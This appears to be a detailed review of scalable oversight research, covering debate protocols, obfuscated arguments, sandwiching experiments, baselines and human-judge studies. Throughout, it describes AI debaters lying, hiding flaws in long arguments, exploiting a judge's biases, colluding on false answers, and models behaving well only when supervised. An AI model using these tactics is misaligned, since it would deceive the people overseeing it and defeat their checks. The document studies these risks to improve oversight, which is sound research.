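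For example, suppose Alice says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. Bob disagrees, so Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
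| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

Alice has now claimed that 57 is prime. The judge sees that 57 is 3 times 19, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime anywhere in the range, but the counts for her two halves must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is always wrong. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds and still end with one number to check. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

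### What the theorem assumes

The judge must be right about the final step. Many people would mistake 57 for a prime, and Alice would win if the judge did. Training would then teach debaters to steer disputes towards numbers that look prime but aren't, which is another form of reward hacking. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest using the majority verdict of several judges, but this would not remove an error the judges share. They also expect human judging to be too slow for every debate in training, so they propose a reward model that predicts the judge's verdict, though debaters could exploit that model too.

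The final step may also be small but unfamiliar to the judge. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob dispute a proof thousands of pages long and narrow their disagreement to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows some mathematics might see that the inference follows without knowing what the words mean. The researchers expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

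Debate also assumes optimal play, which no trained system achieves. Two debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer need to, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. In the prime-counting example, Bob also needs to know which half of Alice's count is false, so he has to be able to count the primes himself.

The 2018 paper's one quantitative experiment used images instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, which supports making debaters state their answers first. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel,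 and they chose their moves using a search that could query the judge freely. Later debate experiments used human judges.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob beat Alice because he could always tell which half was wrong, but debaters cannot always do this. In the experiments reported in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), people played both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

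RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but no practical method is known for finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factors, arguing that none lies below some number X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but cannot tell which without making progress on factoring the number. The debate can continue into smaller and smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor, as the dishonest debater says.

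The honest debater's argument is a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof contains a mistake they can't locate. The judge then hears the same exchange whether the long argument is sound or flawed, with one side defending it and the other insisting that it contains a hidden error.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could learn to reject this trick. The physics arguments concerned them more because the honest and dishonest versions looked alike. A debater builds one by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating the process. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has several false claims to build on. Barnes and Christiano could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They report examples but no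 win rates, so their work shows that skilled people can use the tactic, but not how often it would defeat a good judge.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find any flaw in it. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They thought the same requirement applied to amplification, and that many important decisions would not meet it.

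### Cross-examination and doubly-efficient debate

Cross-examination deals with ambiguity, which is an easier problem than obfuscation. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 0 and 14, with four between 0 and 7 and three between 7 and 14. If Bob challenges the first half, she lists 2, 3, 5 and 7. If he challenges the second, she lists 7, 11 and 13. She can defend either half by changing what "between" means, even though the total is wrong.

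*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the remedy, which came from work at OpenAI in late 2019. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. Bob can later ask Alice's copy whether "between" includes the number 7, and the copy does not know which half he has challenged. Alice must either commit to one meaning or contradict herself on the record. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time even to check.

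The method is hard to test with human debaters because researchers can't copy a person's state as they can a model's. AISI lists replicating the method's benefit in human experiments as an open problem. The method also doesn't address obfuscation, since a debater can answer every question consistently without knowing where the error is.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead requires Alice to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the person judges only that step. This rules out the RSA trick, because Alice would need to write a line for every possible factor. The paper proves that the honest debater can always win using a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

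The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. In a version that allows for variation in people's answers, the printed constants give about 20 million judgements, even if the conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual answers. In that version, a step can be a prediction about how people would answer, rather than a claim that is either true or false. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might exclude one study and predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

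The weakness of this approach is that the AI system has to write everything out. A model that writes software would have to document how and why each piece of its code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce. Recursive debate was meant to avoid this problem by going into detail on only one part of the argument in each round.

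### Prover-estimator debate and the need for stability

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, uses recursion again, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she is right about the direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate as the standard.

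Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 100 sub-claims to be true, and one is false, but neither side can tell which. Bob says the conclusion is false and gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one sub-claim to be false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is only one percentage point too low, and Alice's reward is so small that she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

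Now suppose that Alice is honest, all 100 sub-claims are true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one point on each sub-claim, so Alice again earns very little. The protocol cannot tell the two cases apart and rejects the argument in both.

Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if it meets this condition for every value of ε:

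`if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε`

A low ρ means that a step is robust. If a step needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. ρ is much lower for a drug claim that depends on a majority of 90 studies, 60 of which support it. The claim loses its majority only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. Overturning 15 of them at random would certainly make the claim fail, and each would have a one-in-four chance of being chosen, so ρ is 4.

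An honest estimator still wins on average against an unstable false argument, but the protocol may also reject true answers whose supporting arguments are unstable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

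The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability did not support the main theorem. The guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a step. With ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, so Alice could not present all 90 studies in one step. AISI's agenda says that nobody has tested the protocol empirically and proposes a trial with human participants.

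In October 2026, Li and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can object that Alice's step is too sensitive, and she loses if the calculation confirms it. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support her but at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must fail, so one random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her, even if Bob doesn't know which studies are bad. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

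The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of the argument. With ρ at 4 and five levels, it may be as low as 1 in 1,024 per debate, so Bob would need about a thousand debates to expect one success. Checking every branch with 99 sub-claims at each level would take more than nine billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions without being able to inspect how they reach their answers. Within that model, this proves what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, and such protocols still cannot reliably check long arguments that depend on every step.

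*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single AI system and an efficient checking algorithm instead of two debaters, but it still requires structure. Li and colleagues write that the method works if the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers follow a particular algebraic pattern.

### Resolving a disagreement instead of winning it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the AI systems should compete. In their protocol, two strong models, called consultants, start with different answers. In each turn, they identify the premise or inference on which their disagreement depends (the crux), and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion.

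The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was initially right. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading each consultant's separate case | 57.0% |
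| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, 8 of them statistically clear. Most of the gain came from the second pair of consultants (21.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the first pair). With the first pair, judges did better on average when they only read the two separate cases.

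After debate, the judges were about as accurate as if they had guessed between the two answers, so they could not tell which debater was right. Disagreement resolution did not make them much better at judging. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases reported for GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. It would have accepted a shared mistake just as readily. Always trusting the stronger consultant would have worked even better, although an overseer may not know which consultant is stronger.

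Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, it led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest of three judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants reason honestly and follow instructions, whereas debate was designed for systems that might not. Two dishonest consultants could satisfy the disagreement resolution protocol by agreeing on a false answer.

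## How can a protocol be tested when the overseer cannot check the answers?

Researchers testing an oversight protocol need to know the correct answers, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an overseer accepted a good argument or fell for a bad one. But scalable oversight concerns work that nobody can check, so they choose questions that somebody can answer and keep the answers from the overseer. The reason the overseer doesn't know the answer affects what the experiment can show, since an overseer who lacks one fact may do much better than one who can't follow the reasoning.

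### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the best-known design, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements the more capable group would make. Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had learned from a great deal of medical text but tended to write like a random internet user. People without medical training would try to get reliable advice from it, and clinicians would assess that advice.

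The experts must not take part until the end, because if clinicians' corrections reached the model during training, the experiment would only show that clinicians can train a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they believe it is reliable, and the experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because in real use there would be no experts to reveal a failure.

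*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A user who can neither fully specify a product nor check the finished code supervises a model that writes the requirements document. The researchers measure how close this supervision comes to what an expert could achieve.

A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the problem had a good solution, comparing the non-experts to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. People have hired lawyers for centuries, the commenter argued, yet an owner who also knows the law would still usually get a better contract. Cotra replied to such worries that attempting the task could lead to new methods.

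Sandwiching also requires people who are better than the model. Cotra suggested that if the same techniques helped people at several levels of ability and in several subjects, there would be no particular reason for them to stop working once a model overtook the best expert. Sandwiching can't test this extrapolation. Cotra also accepted that the design does little to address a model that behaves well in training but causes harm once unsupervised.

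### Other ways to create a gap

Researchers have found cheaper ways to put a judge at a disadvantage:

| Gap | How researchers create it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Only the AI can read a story or report, or the judge has too little time to read it | Reasoning that the judge could not follow even with the text in view |
| Unfamiliar subject | Non-specialists judge answers about law or surgery | Problems that defeat specialists too, and facts that nobody can look up |
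| Weaker judge | A small model judges a larger one | Human biases and fatigue, and human knowledge that models lack |
| Unequal tools | The AI has a calculator and the judge does not | Any advantage in judgement, since the same tool would close the gap |

The gap between what the AI knows and what the judge knows is easiest to close when it comes from a text that only the AI can read. If the AI can quote the relevant passage and the judge can trust the quotation, one line may settle the question, whereas no quotation would settle whether a long proof is valid.

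A weaker model is a convenient judge because researchers can run it thousands of times. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses weaker models as judges and acknowledges another gap between experiment and theory. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only after the debaters have trained against the judge's verdicts, but the study used existing models without that training. This made the test easier in one important way, because the models had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

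### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching in 2022. People chatted with a model but did not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The model had 52 billion parameters and had been trained as a helpful assistant. In one task, people answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and professional subjects. In the other, they answered questions from QuALITY, a set about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story.

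Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and then 100 different ones without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

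The researchers got the model's best score by sampling 20 lines of reasoning and keeping the one that a reward model rated highest. People working with the model beat that score by about 10 points on both tasks. They learned to trust its facts more than its long arguments, and to restart the conversation and ask again when they suspected an error.

Bowman and colleagues excluded the strongest participant from each group, which left four people per task. One of the two excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions without help and the other scored 89% on the stories, so neither fitted the role of a non-expert. Excluding them makes sense for sandwiching, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first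 and second halves of the assisted work.

Access to the model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. On 84 of those questions the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% but was right on only 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was too unreliable for high-stakes use, and presented the experiment as evidence that researchers could study the problem with existing models.

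### A gain without any checking

A person and a model can beat either one alone even if the person never evaluates anything the model says. Suppose someone is certain of the answer to 20% of the questions, and is right about all of those. They answer these themselves and copy the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right on 75% of questions of either kind, the pair scores

`20% + (80% × 75%) = 80%`

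The pair is 5 points better than the model because the person corrects its mistakes on questions they already know. The gain is always the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate, so it shrinks as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Pair's accuracy | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| 98% | 98.4% | 0.4 points |

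Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that this strategy explains part of the 2022 result. They reanalysed the original conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in an unpublished replication with a stronger model. If cross-examination were responsible for the gain, one might expect accuracy to be higher in longer conversations.

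The scores fit this explanation too. A person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 57%, as the unassisted participants did. If they took the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%, close to the assisted participants' 75.4%. This match could be a coincidence, because people can partly know an answer, and the questions they find easy are often easy for models too. The message counts could also have another explanation, since people probably ask more about harder questions and get more of them wrong whatever strategy they use.

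People knew almost nothing about the stories before they started, so they had few answers of their own to contribute. The number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, yet people still beat the model by 10 points. Participants described asking the model for quotations and then searching the story for them. They could check its answers this way because the story was on the screen.

### Testing people on questions they do not know

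Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. They chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three in four, which meant that anyone who always copied its answer would score 75%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports the results of the preliminary experiment, in which 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They scored 55% before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. The chance of a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

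The two-sided arguments did help on questions that the model got wrong. The extended version also looks at the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false answers were consistent, whether it was mistaken or lying.

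The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They stated a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, updated the probability, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. They were not allowed to use AI tools. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check its answer.

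People with this guidance scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 8 points, so it could have missed a small benefit. The guidance was also mediocre, as specialists found when they reviewed it for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this guidance than against guidance in general.

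Another ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main groups, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main groups varied much less. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have pulled both weak and strong participants towards its accuracy of 75%, but a comparison with ten people who weren't randomly assigned can't establish that.

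People's average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But someone who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. For example, if a search exposes a wrong answer 40% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one, a person who starts at 75% confidence should move to about 83% after finding no error and to zero after finding one. Across many wrong answers, their average confidence should fall from 75% to 50%.

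Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. One participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. The rise also appeared among people recruited in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Confirmation bias is therefore plausible, but everyone in the two main groups saw the AI's answer before searching, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing that answer from the effect of web pages that non-specialists misunderstood.

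### The baseline decides the verdict

Whether a protocol counts as a success depends on what researchers compare it with. In consultancy, a common comparison in debate research, one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would itself give. The 73% scored by people who read arguments for both answers in the preliminary experiment looks very different against each baseline:

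| Baseline | Its accuracy | How 73% compares |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who always believes an assigned consultant | 50% (by design) | 23 points better |
| The person alone | 55% | 18 points better |
| Open consultancy (chatting with the model) | 69% | 4 points better, not statistically clear |
| Plain deference to the model | 75% | 2 points worse, not statistically clear |

Ordinary consultancy is useful for studying persuasion because the consultant argues for wrong answers as often as right ones. But it is an easy baseline to beat, since judges should do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which a protocol beat open consultancy.

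The open consultant in these experiments was also milder than the one Roger proposed in *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post. Roger suggested training the AI to be as convincing as possible for whichever answer it chose. It would then defend the truth only if the truth were easier to defend, so the result would depend on how well the judge resists persuasion. The GPT models in these experiments had no such training and usually gave their honest best answer.

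Deferring to the model becomes a harder baseline to beat as models improve. Compared with deference, an overseer gains a point by correcting a wrong answer and loses one by rejecting a right answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, the overseer must be at least three times as likely to overturn any given wrong answer as a right one to avoid making the result worse. If the model is right 98% of the time, they must be at least 49 times as likely. Even an overseer who caught every error would do no better than deference if they also rejected about 2% of the right answers.

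High accuracy does not make deference a good protocol, because an overseer who always defers to the system catches none of its errors. If one missed error could be catastrophic and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, a protocol that catches more errors may be worth using even if it lowers overall accuracy. Studies should therefore report accuracy separately for the system's right and wrong answers, as Recchia and colleagues did.

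### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose a side on school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on judge accuracy than any protocol that pairs a strong AI with a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight.

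Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an AI gains by telling the truth. Researchers run the protocol twice on each question, telling the AI to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. They record how strongly the judge believes the AI each time:

`score difference = log(belief when it argues for the truth) − log(belief when it argues for the falsehood)`

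If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 80% in one run and the false answer 60% in the other, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes both answers completely, so the difference is zero and the AI has no reason to be honest.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of which had a calculator. They reported a version of the score based on squared errors, which works out to twice the plain difference between the two probabilities. Halving their figures gives:

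| Protocol | Belief in the truth minus belief in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 0.68 to 0.71 |

This judge was much easier to mislead after questioning a consultant than after reading a single argument. Debate did best, but only modestly better than the judge alone. The judge could evidently solve many of the problems without help, so they were too easy to show much about overseeing a far more capable system. The measure also depends on today's models imitating dishonesty well when told to, and an average over many questions can hide a rare failure that matters more than all the others.

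### Finding the flaw as well as the wrong answer

A judge can also reject a faulty argument for a bad reason. In the database example, a reviewer might block the command because deletions make her nervous, without noticing that the command named the live table. A test that records only her verdict would count this as a success, but a reviewer who relies on that habit would also block harmless deletions and approve harmful commands that don't delete anything.

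*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets in which experts have marked the errors in long solutions. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and Lojban, with sentence-by-sentence annotations. The datasets range from 190 usable solutions in mathematics to 1,266 items in programming. The evaluation treats deciding whether a solution is flawed and identifying what is wrong with it as separate tasks.

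Models that were good at recognising flawed solutions were not always good at naming the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the flaw. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but gave the wrong reasons. The best model found the problem in 40% of these, and human programmers found it in 26%. Experts often disagreed about these items, so some of the low scores may reflect ambiguity in the task.

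These datasets also show how quickly experts can lose the advantage over the model that a sandwiching experiment relies on. On the medical solutions, the best model identified the error 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician. A panel of clinicians might have done better, and a Claude model judged whether each description matched the expert's, which could have favoured some styles of explanation. Even so, models released by 2025 matched or exceeded the human baseline on most of the datasets. Researchers can still use the datasets by having a weak model judge a stronger one, with the experts' annotations as the answer key, but that experiment no longer tests a human overseer.

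### When no single expert has the answer

Some questions span so many fields that no one person can give the right answer. A cardiologist might know that one of four possible diagnoses is wrong, but not which of the other three is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgements like these to estimate a system's accuracy without needing any of the right answers.

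For example, suppose specialists rule out one wrong diagnosis in each case, and each of the three wrong diagnoses is equally likely to be the one they rule out. When the system is wrong, it will have chosen the ruled-out diagnosis a third of the time. If it chooses ruled-out diagnoses in 5% of all cases, it must be wrong in about 15%, so its accuracy is about 85%.

The researchers tested their estimates on benchmarks with known answers and found that the estimates could measure a model's performance. The simple version of the calculation, though, depends on specialists being equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If the model's mistakes are the wrong options that specialists find most plausible, they will seldom rule them out, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

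## Do people judge better after AIs argue or criticise?

The theory of debate assumes that a judge will recognise a lie once an opponent has pointed it out. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on people by giving them a question with a known answer, a case for that answer and a case for a wrong one. Some studies found no benefit, while others found gains of more than 20 points. OpenAI has also tested critics, which look for faults in a piece of work instead of arguing for an answer.

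### The early experiments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about 5,000-word stories. Each argument came with short quotations. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds per question and access to the whole story. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

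The writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out weaknesses in the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% with all the arguments, not a significant difference.

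In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two people who had read it argued for opposite answers and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Most of the participants belonged to New York University's student debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, where a single person argued for an assigned answer.

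The team then read the roughly two dozen mistakes in each condition. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy four months after the debates began and the mix of participants changed over time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy.

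In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' arguments by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each and using the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges, who again could not see the story, were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Debate made them nearly as accurate as people who can read the story without a time limit, who score at least 89% on such questions. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. Among verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the total, accuracy was 94%.

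### Help from a critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes a model based on GPT-4 and trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, which gave the team examples with known faults. Contractors also compared reviews, and the team used their preferences to train the critic.

On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some that did not exist. People who wrote reviews with its help caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The study measured the quality of the reviews, so it does not show how often readers would make the right decision about the code.

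OpenAI later built an automatic reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), its researchers explain that they accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers start to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. The paper reports experience with a product and has no comparison group of developers who worked without the reviewer.

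### Judges who already hold a view

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with almost no opinion. In 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which many people had made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. In each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies, GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources the researchers had supplied.

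| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. In the mainstream group, it beat consultancy by 15 points, largely because consultancy misled so many judges. Judges in this group switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not significant.

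Consultancy left judges' average accuracy roughly unchanged because it had two large, opposite effects. In the published subgroups, accuracy started at about 61%, then rose to about 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell to about 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. These effects cancelled out because the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

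These figures also allow a rough comparison between debate and open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. If judges responded to such a consultant in the same way, it would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate. It is unclear whether GPT-4o would have been right that often, since its accuracy was only 69.8% when it judged the debates itself. Its accuracy as a judge was higher, at 78.5%, when the researchers showed the participants' demographic profiles and beliefs to both it and the debaters.

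Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

### Debates on unfamiliar science

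In the experiment with the most participants, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed judgements from 507 people recruited online. The researchers picked ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

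One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. The debater defending the truth cited Concorde's commercial service. The other debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," before it had seen that argument.

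Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let the researchers roughly balance each condition between people with correct and incorrect general beliefs. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

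| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 to 73 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 to 68 | 0.028 |
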